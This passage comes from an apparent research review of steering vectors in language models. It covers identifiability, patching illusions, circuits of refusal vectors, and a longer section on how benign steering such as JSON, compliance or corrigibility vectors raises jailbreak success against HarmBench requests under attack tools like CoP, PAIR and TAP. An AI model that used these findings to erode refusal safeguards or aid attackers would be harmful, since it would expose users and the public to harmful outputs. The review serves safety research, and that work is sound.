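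| Model and trait | R | Estimated effect of u relative to v | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 0.49 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Llama, humour | 0.64 | 0.83 | 96% |
| Llama, politeness | 0.65 | 0.86 | 91% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.75 | 1.13 | 93% |
| Qwen, formality | 0.76 | 1.17 | 94% |
| Qwen, humour | 0.90 | 2.06 | 81% |

For Llama, a random direction seems to move the logits somewhat less than the steering vector does, and only about half as much for formality. For Qwen's humour vector, a random direction appears to move them twice as far as the steering vector does. Exact equivalence would require an R of zero, and none of the six cases is close to that.

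The last column gives the share of prompts on which v and v + u lead to the same most likely next token. These shares are high, but models often prefer one token by such a wide margin that it remains the most likely even after a sizeable change in the logits. It would help to know how often the most likely token is the same with v as with no steering. The distances suggest that this might happen often. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so a total distance of 43.73 means a typical change of about 0.11 per logit. If one token's logit rises by that much while another's stays the same, the odds between them shift by about 12%. The steering is therefore gentle on average, though some tokens may have shifted much more.

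The logit test therefore counts against observational equivalence, which requires equal outputs. It doesn't rule out trait-equivalence, since a perturbation could change the logits without making the text more or less formal. But the trait tests used a u of length 1, while the logit test used a u as long as v, so Venkatesh and Kurapath don't show that the perturbations that changed the logits this much left the trait scores unchanged.

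### What the "null-space fractions" measure

The fourth version also reports "null-space fractions" of 94% for one model and 86% for the other. Venkatesh and Kurapath calculate these fractions, like their effective ranks, from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts and not from the Jacobian, so they are not direct evidence for the large null space that the proof needs.

The directions in which activations don't vary can be completely different from the directions that later layers ignore. Suppose three prompts have the activations (1, 0, 2), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 5, 2). The third coordinate never varies, so it is a null direction of the covariance matrix. But the next layer might multiply that coordinate by 100, in which case steering along it would have a large effect. Later layers might also ignore the first two coordinates, even though both vary.

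With 200 prompts, the covariance also has a rank of at most 199 (one less than the number of prompts, because the calculation subtracts the average activation). Thousands of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would therefore count as null even in a model that responded strongly to all of them. Using 100 prompts would have made the apparent null space even larger.

In the version with three traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they do not directly measure the size of the null space.

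### Seven recipes for the same behaviour

Braun and colleagues compute vectors for the same behaviour in seven ways and see how much the results differ, rather than starting from one vector and disturbing it. They use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, with 250 questions for making each vector and 500 for testing it.

The seven recipes come from three choices: whether the prompt already includes the answer, whether it begins with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it includes five worked examples. These choices give eight combinations, but with no answer, instruction or examples, the two prompts in a pair would be identical. Each of the other seven combinations yields a difference in means. The test questions are always plain prompts.

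For each test question, Braun and colleagues take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtract the logit of the other answer. They measure a vector's effect by how much steering changes this gap. If the logits are 2.0 and 3.0 without steering and 2.5 and 2.8 with it, the gap goes from −1.0 to −0.3 and the effect is +0.7. A vector that does nothing scores zero, so two useless vectors can't be mistaken for two good ones.

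On average over the 36 sets, all seven recipes had a positive effect, and none clearly outperformed the others. But their vectors often pointed in different directions. When the recipes used the same questions, the cosines between their vectors ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, because when Braun and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and drew new samples of 200 to 500 questions, the cosines were above 0.99.

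This is the most convincing evidence here for trait-equivalence. Nearly perpendicular vectors can do about equally well on the same test, and better than no steering. But the evidence comes from one older model and from multiple-choice questions, and finding no clearly best recipe is weaker than showing that the recipes are equally good. Braun and colleagues also didn't examine what else the vectors changed.

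It also doesn't show that the model has several separate directions for one behaviour. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of only 0.1, but if the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, both have exactly the same effect, and only one direction matters. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 could each have a cosine of about 0.26 with the same useful direction. The rest of each vector might reflect how it was made, such as whether the prompt had an instruction or an answer at the end. One test would be to remove the shared part from the vectors and see whether the rest still steers the model.

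### Averages hide opposite effects

Even the vectors that work on average fail on many questions. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one in about a third of samples. The share was 3% in some sets of questions and 50% in others. Braun and colleagues note that Tan and colleagues found a similar overall share in 2024. Tan and colleagues also found that success depends mostly on which behaviour one tries to steer.

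Two trait-equivalent vectors may therefore fail on different questions. One might help on questions about politics and backfire on ethics, while the other does the reverse. A developer who swapped them would then change the model's answers on both topics.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked poorly when the activation differences from individual pairs of prompts pointed in many directions. When these differences closely matched the direction of the steering vector, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer samples the wrong way. In the earlier example of polite and rude prompts, the differences (2, 0, −1) and (2, 2, 1) agree fairly well with their average, the steering vector (2, 1, 0), with cosines of 0.80 and 0.89. Steering also worked better when activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separate along the steering vector.

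In his master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that adding one fixed vector is often too simple, because the model's representation of the behaviour isn't a straight line. The correlations don't prove this, but they suggest that some behaviours may have no single direction to find, and that each recipe may produce a different rough approximation to something more complicated. The argument about uniqueness tends to leave out this possibility.

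*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why steering might backfire. In its theory, a vector's net effect is its push towards the target concept minus interference from other concepts that it also changes. Different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference vector but different amounts of interference, so the difference vector and the steering vector aren't always enough to predict whether steering will help or hurt. This result depends on the paper's assumptions about how concepts combine. If those assumptions are roughly right, researchers have to run the steered model on each kind of prompt to find out the effect.

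## What would show that a steering direction is meaningful?

Many different vectors may get the same score, so a good score can't show that a direction is meaningful, in the sense that the model uses it to represent the concept. Some researchers therefore add assumptions about how models represent concepts, hoping that only one vector will satisfy them. Others trace what a vector does inside the model.

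### Four assumptions that might single out one vector

In an earlier version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions that they say would make a steering vector identifiable. They argue for each one mathematically but leave the experiments to future work.

The first condition is that activations are built from statistically independent factors. Suppose an activation combines formality z₁ and politeness z₂:

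h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Someone could define a new factor z₁′ = z₁ + 2z₂ and describe the same activation as

h = z₁′v₁ + z₂(v₂ − 2v₁)

Now the politeness direction seems to be v₂ − 2v₁, and the activations fit both descriptions equally well. But if z₁ and z₂ are independent, z₁′ and z₂ are not, because z₁′ contains z₂. Requiring independence therefore rules out the second description. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the description with independent factors.

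It works only if at most one factor follows a bell curve. If formality and politeness are each either +1 or −1, the four combinations form the corners of a square, whose orientation is visible. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, the points form a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated.

Language models probably don't meet this independence condition on ordinary text, where formal writing tends to be polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath call independence an idealisation. A researcher could write equal numbers of polite and rude formal letters, but she would have to balance every other factor too. ICA also works only if there are no more factors than dimensions in the residual stream, and a model may represent far more concepts than that. Even if ICA worked, it would show how activations vary, but not whether later layers use that variation.

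Sparsity, the next condition, means that nearly all the coordinates of the true vector are zero. Take the Jacobian

J = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]]

and suppose that steering changes the two logits by (1, 1). Both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would do that, and so would any vector of the form (t, t, 1 − t). Only (0, 0, 1) has a single nonzero coordinate. A computer can find it by choosing the solution whose coordinates have the smallest total size, ignoring signs.

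For this method to be reliable with s nonzero coordinates, J must stretch all sparse vectors by similar amounts. The formal requirement is

(1 − δ)|v|² ≤ |Jv|² ≤ (1 + δ)|v|²

for every v with at most 2s nonzero coordinates, where δ is below about 0.41. The stretch factors must then lie between roughly 0.77 and 1.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that Jacobians typically don't satisfy this without careful choice of prompts.

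A more basic problem is that sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. A rotation can turn (0, 0, 1) into a vector with no zeros. The residual stream has no special coordinates, so anyone who assumes sparsity needs a reason to expect it in the ones they use.

The easiest condition for researchers to arrange is variety in the prompts. A formality vector from academic text may also capture jargon, one from business text may capture a professional tone, and one from legal text may capture precise wording. Suppose the three vectors are (2, 3, 0, 0), (2, 0, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 3). Only the first coordinate is nonzero in all three, so it's the best candidate for formality. Averaging the vectors gives (2, 1, 1, 1), which shrinks the other coordinates from 3 to 1 but doesn't remove them.

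Venkatesh and Kurapath propose a stricter method, invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation from which the same predictor works best in every environment. They concede that this doesn't guarantee a unique answer. When there are several factors, the method may recover only mixtures of them. It also can't remove a confound that is present in every environment, such as longer sentences in formal texts.

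The last condition is consistency across layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a real concept should pass coherently from layer to layer, while a null direction at layer 8 would generally stop being null by layer 12 and so give itself away. This argument conflicts with the chain rule. If W describes how a small change at layer 8 affects layer 12, then

J₈ = J₁₂W

so J₈v₀ = 0 means that J₁₂(Wv₀) = 0 as well. A direction that has no first-order effect on the output from layer 8 can't acquire one on the way. Checking several layers could still expose an accident of how someone computed a vector at one of them, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the proof.

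### Recovering concepts from pairs of texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that two texts differ in only some of the concepts under study. This is a more natural use of sparsity than assuming that a steering vector has few nonzero coordinates.

One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change (the opening adjective, the colour and the texture), while the shape and the object stay the same. A sparse shift autoencoder doesn't need labels for these changes. It takes the difference between the model's activations for the two phrases and learns to rebuild it from as few concept changes as possible.

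To see why this helps, suppose that only colour changes in some pairs and only texture changes in others. With the right axes, the changes might be (3, 0) and (0, 2), which have one nonzero number each. If the first axis instead adds the two concepts together, the changes become (3, 0) and (2, 2), and the average number of nonzeros rises from 1 to 1.5. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any such mixing makes the changes less sparse on average. The sparsest solution therefore recovers each concept's direction, but not its scale or the order of the concepts.

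The proof assumes that activations depend linearly on concepts and that the number of changing concepts doesn't exceed the number of dimensions. The pairs must also be varied enough that, among those that leave a given concept unchanged, every other concept changes at least once. If politeness and formality always change together, no amount of data will separate them. The concepts may still be correlated, so this assumption is much weaker than the independence that ICA requires.

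Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. The scores below measure how closely the learned dimensions match known labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison methods are GemmaScope, which is a public collection of ordinary SAEs, and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that learns from the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe, with labels |
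|---|---|---|---|
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method does best on data the researchers built themselves, where they knew which concepts varied. For refusal, it beats GemmaScope by less than the variation between its own runs (0.04), and the probe does far better than both. The theorem shows that unique recovery is possible in principle, but these results don't show that anyone has achieved it for refusal.

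Joshi and colleagues also expected better recovery to bring better steering. In most of their comparisons it did, and a vector for translating English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects. But when they gave the autoencoder more dimensions than there were concepts, steering improved even as the match with the labels got substantially worse. A good steering score was therefore a poor guide to whether the method had found the right concepts. (By steering they mostly mean how closely a steered activation points towards the activation of the target text. They tested generated text only for gendered pronouns.)

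### The same outputs with different angles

Instead of looking for the right vector in one model, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask what two models must have in common if they always give the same probabilities for the next token. They write the model's final representation of a prompt x as f(x) and its vector for a possible next token y as g(y). The probability of y is proportional to

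exp(f(x) · g(y))

Earlier researchers had shown that if the representations have the same number of dimensions and fill the whole space, f in one model must be an invertible linear transformation of f in the other. Such transformations preserve parallel lines, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it's parallel in the other too. Marconato and colleagues extend the analysis to models of different sizes and to representations that don't fill the space. They prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none.

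This supports the idea that directions are meaningful, because a property that every equivalent model shares can't be an accident of how one of them stores its numbers. But the theorem concerns the final representation, and most steering happens in the middle of the network. The theorem also doesn't cover the parts of the representation that have no effect on the dot product. Two equivalent models can differ freely in those parts, and Marconato and colleagues illustrate a case in which parallelograms in one model are distorted in the other.

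Angles are weaker evidence than parallel lines because they can change with the choice of coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rewriting the final layer in other coordinates with an invertible matrix A leaves the probabilities unchanged. If A doubles the first coordinate of each token vector, the matching change halves the first coordinate of each prompt vector. Two perpendicular directions for prompts, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Their cosine goes from 0 to −0.6, but the model's behaviour stays the same.

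For any two vectors that don't lie on the same line, some choice of A makes them perpendicular. A cosine of 0.3 between two steering vectors therefore depends partly on the coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product in 2023 as a way to choose better coordinates. They pick A so that concepts that can vary separately, such as a text's language and the gender of the person it describes, have perpendicular directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, notes that this uses the same geometry for reading concepts from activations and for steering with directions.

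According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Comparing raw cosines means treating two representations as the same only if they differ by a rotation (and perhaps an overall change of scale), while a test of whether two steps are parallel can allow any invertible linear transformation.

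Braun and colleagues, and Venkatesh and Kurapath, all report low raw cosines. These show that the vectors differ as lists of numbers, but not how differently the model responds to them. The causal inner product is defined for the final layer, so it doesn't directly correct these cosines. Comparing the effects Jv and Jv′ on many prompts would be more informative, because those effects don't depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream.

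### Can an intervention create the pathway it seems to find?

Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a direction matters. They run a model on two prompts, copy part of the activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's output changes to match the first's. If the output changes this way when they copy only the component along a single direction, that seems to show that the direction carries the information.

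Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that patching a direction can give misleading results. The direction may combine a disconnected part, which varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally doesn't vary. Patching then changes the dormant part by an amount that depends on the disconnected part, and this changes the output.

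A model with three numbers per token can show this. Its activation is (x, 0, x) and its logit is 2h₂ + h₃. The second coordinate is always 0, so the logit depends only on the third. On one prompt x = 4, which gives the activation (4, 0, 4) and a logit of 4. On another x = 2, which gives (2, 0, 2) and a logit of 2. Patching the component along (1, 1, 0) from the first prompt into the second changes the second activation to (3, 1, 2) and its logit to 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, the same as on the first prompt. The patch changes the logit through the second coordinate, which the model does not otherwise use, and leaves the third unchanged.

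Removing the direction doesn't reveal the mistake either. Subtracting the component of (x, 0, x) along (1, 1, 0) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), which gives a logit of 0 for every x. An experimenter would see that copying the direction transfers the answer and deleting it destroys the answer, and might reasonably conclude that the model uses this direction.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under this definition. The same model roughly illustrates the problem. The correct direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −½, 1), and a dormant part, (0, ½, 0). The activation varies along the disconnected part, but pushing along it changes the logit by 2 × (−½) + 1 = 0. The activation never varies along the dormant part, but pushing along it does change the logit. One could exclude this split by requiring the parts to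 be perpendicular, but then whether a direction counts as an illusion would depend on angles, which depend on the coordinates. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in real models came from the way they trained and evaluated their directions.

Splitting a direction into parts doesn't show whether it's the right one, but an intervention can still work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. One warning sign is an activation that no ordinary prompt produces, such as the second coordinate in the example, which is always 0 until the patch sets it to 1.

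The same thing could happen in steering, though the risk depends on how the vector is found. Difference in means on the two prompts gives (2, 0, 2). This includes the useless first coordinate but leaves out the dormant second one, because the prompts don't differ there. An optimiser that searches for any vector that raises the logit can also use the second coordinate, and may even give it more weight, since a push there has twice the effect.

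### Following a vector through the network

Researchers have also traced refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model, they compared a difference-in-means vector with two vectors made by other methods. They looked for each vector's circuit, the connections between model components that carry its effect to the output. About 10% of the connections accounted for most of the effect, and the circuits for different vectors at the same layer were largely interchangeable.

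Many of these connections involve attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head computes scores that determine which tokens it reads from, then copies information from them. When the researchers froze the scores at their unsteered values, steering lost 8.83% of its effect on average. Freezing the copied information removed 64% of the effect. The vectors therefore work mainly by changing what the heads copy, and much less by changing which tokens they read from.

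This also helped to explain vectors that looked meaningless. In Gemma, the tokens that best matched one of the vectors had nothing to do with refusal, but after the vector had passed through certain heads, the best matches included "prohibition" and "forbidding". The methods didn't match completely, though. Some later heads turned two of the vectors into words about harm, but not the third.

The researchers could set 85% to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The remaining coordinates overlapped between methods more than expected by chance. This gives the sparsity assumption some support, at least for refusal. But zeroing about 40% of the coordinates at random also did little damage, so the original vectors must also spread the same signal over many coordinates. And even if a sparse vector works, it is not necessarily the one the model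 uses.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports a similar concentration in four open models. Steering only 28% to 48% of the components that come before the steering point kept 88% to 101% of the full effect. Steering the remaining components alone mostly failed to produce refusals, which suggests that the effect isn't so redundant that almost any large group of components would produce it.

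Similarity between the circuits that two steering vectors act through is better evidence than cosine similarity between the vectors. Components of the vectors that later layers don't use can lower the cosine similarity, but they have little effect on a comparison of circuits. Similar circuits also show that the vectors produce refusals in a similar way, which similar scores can't show.

A shared circuit still does not prove that the vectors are meaningful. Most ways of making a model refuse may have to pass through the same few late components, in which case even an artificial vector would share the circuit. Vectors that work through a dormant pathway could share that pathway too. A more direct test would compare the circuit for steered refusals with the one the model uses when it refuses a harmful request without steering. Including a vector for an unrelated behaviour would also help show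 how much overlap is normal. The existing circuit comparison covers only one behaviour, with steering at one layer per model, so other concepts may behave differently.

### A concept may have several directions

Refusal may not have a single right vector to search for. Using gradient-based optimisation, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control whether a model refuses, as well as whole cones of such directions.

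Wollschläger and colleagues point out that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Suppose a refusal score is h₁ × h₂. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the effect of pushing along the first depends on h₂. Each unit adds nothing to the score when h₂ = 0 and adds 3 when h₂ = 3. They therefore require that intervening on one direction not change the effect of the other.

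This and the finding that different refusal vectors use interchangeable circuits could both be true. A vector computed for refusal as a whole may blend several mechanisms, and different methods may blend the same ones in different proportions. Searching for directions that don't interfere with each other is an attempt to separate those mechanisms. The optimised directions need an extra check, because a search for anything that changes refusal could also find dormant pathways.

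If refusal has several directions, a steering vector for it could be meaningful without being unique. Measuring how far a harmless vector points along one known refusal direction could then miss that vector's effect on the others.

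## Does steering for a harmless purpose make jailbreaks easier?

A vector's effect on refusal is easier to measure from the model's answers than from the vector's direction. In February 2026, Xiong and colleagues compared attack success rates with and without steering. A vector for compliance and a vector for JSON output each raised the rate in all three of their main models, with and without a jailbreak. The compliance vector is meant to reduce refusals, so the JSON vector is the better test of whether harmless steering has this side effect. Other studies of harmless vectors have found effects ranging from small to very large.

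### The developer steers, the attacker sends prompts

Xiong and colleagues assume that a developer steers a model and then offers it as a service. The attacker can only send prompts and read the replies, and doesn't need to know that the developer is steering the model.

The attacker is in a harder position here than in studies where the attacker does the steering. Anyone who can edit an open model's activations can attack refusal directly and doesn't need a JSON vector. In this case, a jailbreak can become easier only because the developer steered the model for another purpose.

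The three main models are Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both from Meta, and Google's Gemma-7B-it. For the compliance vector, Xiong and colleagues paired each of 100 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca collection with one answer that complies and one that refuses. They used PCA to find the main direction from refusal to compliance and added it at nine layers with a strength of about 1.3.

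The JSON vector comes from pairs of prompts based on 400 questions from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. One prompt in a pair might ask for a list of three fruits, and the other for the same list in JSON. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of prompt. In each model, it was added only at the layer that gave the most valid JSON, at a strength set by a formula.

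Neither set of examples contains a harmful request, but Xiong and colleagues did use harmful requests to help choose the strength of the compliance vector. They tried strengths from 0 to 2 on Llama-3, looking for one that kept refusals rare and answers to harmless questions good. By their description, they counted refusals on 100 harmful questions from SorryBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. They chose 1.3 because answer quality at that strength matched the unsteered model's. A careful developer would have wanted the model to keep refusing harmful questions, and might have chosen a weaker setting.

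### Harmful requests without a jailbreak

Both vectors worked as intended in all three models. Compliance steering could improve Llama-3 much less than Gemma, because Llama-3 refused only 2% of harmless instructions without steering.

Xiong and colleagues then sent each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, without a jailbreak. Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 2% of them when unsteered, 38.5% with the compliance vector and 20% with the JSON vector. Llama-2's rate rose from 0% to 16% with the compliance vector and 11.5% with the JSON vector. Gemma's rose from 3.25% to 25.5% with the compliance vector and 15.5% with the JSON vector.

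Chance can't explain increases this large across 400 requests. The JSON vector raised the number of harmful answers from Llama-2 from 0 to 46. Compliance steering seems like a very poor trade-off for Llama-3, because it removed a few needless refusals and added 146 harmful answers.

The JSON vector had a smaller effect on SorryBench. It lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, according to one automatic judge, and by 2 to 15 points according to another. Refusal rates and attack success rates measure different things, since an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. Still, the size of the JSON vector's effect seems to depend a good deal on the requests and the judge.

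### Harmful requests with automatic attacks

The experiment used three attack programs that rewrite requests, called CoP, PAIR and TAP. CoP already succeeded on most requests when the models were unsteered, and steering raised its success rate. On Llama-2, the rate rose from 77% to 94.25% with compliance steering and to 88.75% with JSON steering.

Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. One way to check this is to compare a vector's effect on requests where CoP failed with its effect on plain requests. Without a jailbreak, the compliance vector made Llama-2 answer 16% of the requests it otherwise refused. CoP alone failed on 23% of requests. If the vector had made Llama-2 answer 16% of those as well, the attack success rate would have risen to only 80.7%, but Xiong and colleagues measured 94.25%.

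The last column of this table repeats that calculation, which is not in the paper, for each model and vector.

| Model and vector | CoP alone | CoP with steering | Expected if steering did no more than on plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, compliance | 77% | 94.25% | 80.7% |
| Llama-2, JSON | 77% | 88.75% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3, compliance | 71% | 81.25% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3, JSON | 71% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
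| Gemma, compliance | 71% | 93.5% | 77.7% |
| Gemma, JSON | 71% | 90.25% | 74.7% |

"Force multiplier" is a fair description for Llama-2 and Gemma, but the Llama-3 results are close to what we would expect if the vector and the attack worked separately. Repeated attempts may explain some of the extra effect in the other two models, because a small weakening can matter a lot to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. If steering raises the chance per attempt to 10%, that figure rises to about 65%.

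Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its table gives the gain from JSON steering on Gemma as 9.25 points, but the two rates in the same row differ by 19.25. In a separate test of a remedy, Xiong and colleagues report a rate of 93% for Llama-3 with CoP and compliance steering, while the main table gives 81.25%. Llama-3's unsteered rate without a jailbreak is given as both 2% and 4%. Different samples of requests may explain the Llama-3 discrepancies. But the gap between 81.25% and 93% is larger than the entire increase the main table shows for that vector, so the exact size of the effect on Llama-3 under attack is uncertain.

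There is much less evidence from PAIR and TAP, because Xiong and colleagues ran them only on Llama-2, with 50 requests. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests without steering, 20% with compliance steering and 14% with JSON steering. The rates for TAP were 20%, 34% and 26%. With JSON steering, PAIR had two more successes than without steering, and TAP had three more. Even the largest increase, from 10 successes to 17, would occur by chance more than one time in ten if the runs were independent and steering made no difference. All four changes are increases, which is consistent with the CoP results but adds little to them.

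### Why the JSON vector is the better test

The compliance vector comes from examples in which a model either answers or refuses harmless instructions. Because none of the instructions are harmful, the examples don't distinguish needless refusals from proper ones, and it's unsurprising that the vector reduced both. The result is a useful warning to developers who want fewer refusals, but it's hardly evidence that steering for an unrelated purpose weakens safety.

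The JSON examples contain no refusals, so an increase in harmful answers is a side effect. Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors change the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally begin. But the paper's first version has no control with random vectors, so the JSON vector may do no more harm than a random vector of the same size. The paper also doesn't report attack success rates for an unsteered model that is asked for JSON in the prompt. If asking for JSON made harmful answers just as common, the format itself would be the cause, and developers wouldn't reduce the risk by replacing steering with a prompt.

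Other vectors for format and language seem to do less damage. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies vectors made from tampered data, but it also tests untampered vectors for comparison. These made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer in Spanish, in French, in lowercase or with bold text. In seven of the eight combinations of model and vector, the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests stayed below 11%, so steering added less than 11 percentage points in those cases and may have added nothing.

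The exception was the lowercase vector in Gemma, with a rate of 25%. It also worked poorly, producing lowercase text for only 14% of harmless prompts. A model can therefore give many harmful answers even when the vector steering it mostly fails at its intended task.

These low rates are compatible with the JSON result, because the experiments differed. Aidakhmetov and colleagues added their vectors only while the model was reading the prompt, whereas Xiong and colleagues also steered while it was writing the answer. The models and judges differed too, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues told their judges to count incoherent or off-topic answers as safe. But the low rates do show that adding a formatting vector doesn't always make a model answer a tenth or more of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

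Xiong and colleagues have become a little more cautious. In the abstract of their first version, they claim that benign steering "systematically erodes" a model's safety margin. In the version listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they changed this to "can erode". That version also covers vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, which are further from refusal than compliance is.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found a similar problem with fine-tuning. Further training could make a model less safe even if the user intended no harm. *SteeringSafety* (2025) cites later work in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety also made models less fair and worse at handling toxic text.

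### Vectors for personality traits

Two other groups tested vectors that change how a model describes its own aims and nature. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown), power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested each model on plain harmful requests and on six kinds of jailbreak, and averaged the results.

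| Model | Average ASR, unsteered | Average ASR, steered | Worst case, unsteered | Worst case, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 20.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 51.2% |

The average jailbreak success rate rises by 10 to 18 percentage points, but the worst-case rate rises by 20 to 47. Llama still resists about seven attacks in eight on average, so a developer who checked only the average would miss that an attacker who found the worst case would succeed about half the time.

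Li and Kasneci chose these three traits because earlier work had found them the easiest to steer, so the vectors for these traits may well have larger side effects than most. Power-seeking is also an odd example of a harmless purpose, since few developers would want more of it. Corrigibility is a better example, because a developer might add a corrigibility vector to make a model safer.

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) tested a corrigibility vector separately. On 320 plain HarmBench requests, the vector raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 45%. The unsteered model's rate was 32.5% when measured again for another experiment in the same paper, so a few points of the increase could be noise, but probably not all 16. A model that becomes more willing to let people correct it may also become more willing to do what they ask, including harmful things, since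 the examples used to build the vector don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

Unsteered rates also differ widely between studies, which makes the studies hard to compare. For unsteered Llama-3.1-8B, Aravindan and colleagues report 25.6% on plain requests, while Li and Kasneci report an average of 1.5%, even though most of their tests involve a jailbreak. The two studies used different requests and judges.

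The effect also depends on how the request is worded. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports changes typically below 15 points on plain requests, but often above 30 points for certain behaviours under jailbreak templates. It also reports bigger changes in larger Qwen models.

### Steering that passes an ordinary safety test

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They found that jailbreaks brought out most of the damage from steering, so a developer who tests only plain harmful requests could miss it.

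Goyal and Daumé's goal was similar to that of Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector, but Goyal and Daumé took more care to protect proper refusals. They added harmful requests with refusals to the examples of good behaviour, and chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. For the jailbreak test, they put each of 25 jailbreak texts from a public collection in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 prompts.

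The next table gives their results for difference in means, one of five methods they tried. The safety score is higher when answers are safer, and is based on harmfulness ratings from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreak texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
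| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

On plain requests, Gemma became slightly safer. With jailbreak texts, all four models became clearly less safe, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about half of its score. The other methods gave the same pattern. Across all five methods, safety on plain requests changed by between −10 and +5 points. Safety with jailbreak texts fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

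One of the five methods removes the part of the vector that points along a direction for proper refusals. This method also lowered safety with jailbreak texts, by 25 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 9 to 12 points in the other models. Goyal and Daumé think this happens because a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless to the model, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages an answer to the harmful one.

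This differs from what Xiong and colleagues found, since their compliance vector greatly weakened safety on plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé chose their examples and steering strength carefully, which probably explains much of the difference, though they also used newer models. If so, developers can protect a steered model against plain harmful requests fairly easily, and jailbreaks are the harder problem. But Goyal and Daumé's vectors also target refusal directly, so the experiment is better evidence that reducing refusals is risky than that harmless steering is risky in general.

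### Newer and better-defended models

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 models came out in 2024. Developers have since changed how they train models to refuse, so a result from Llama 2 may not carry over to newer models.

Xiong and colleagues also ran a small test on a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training against jailbreaks and on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They used 50 HarmBench requests. They tested only the compliance vector because the software for the JSON vector didn't support these models.

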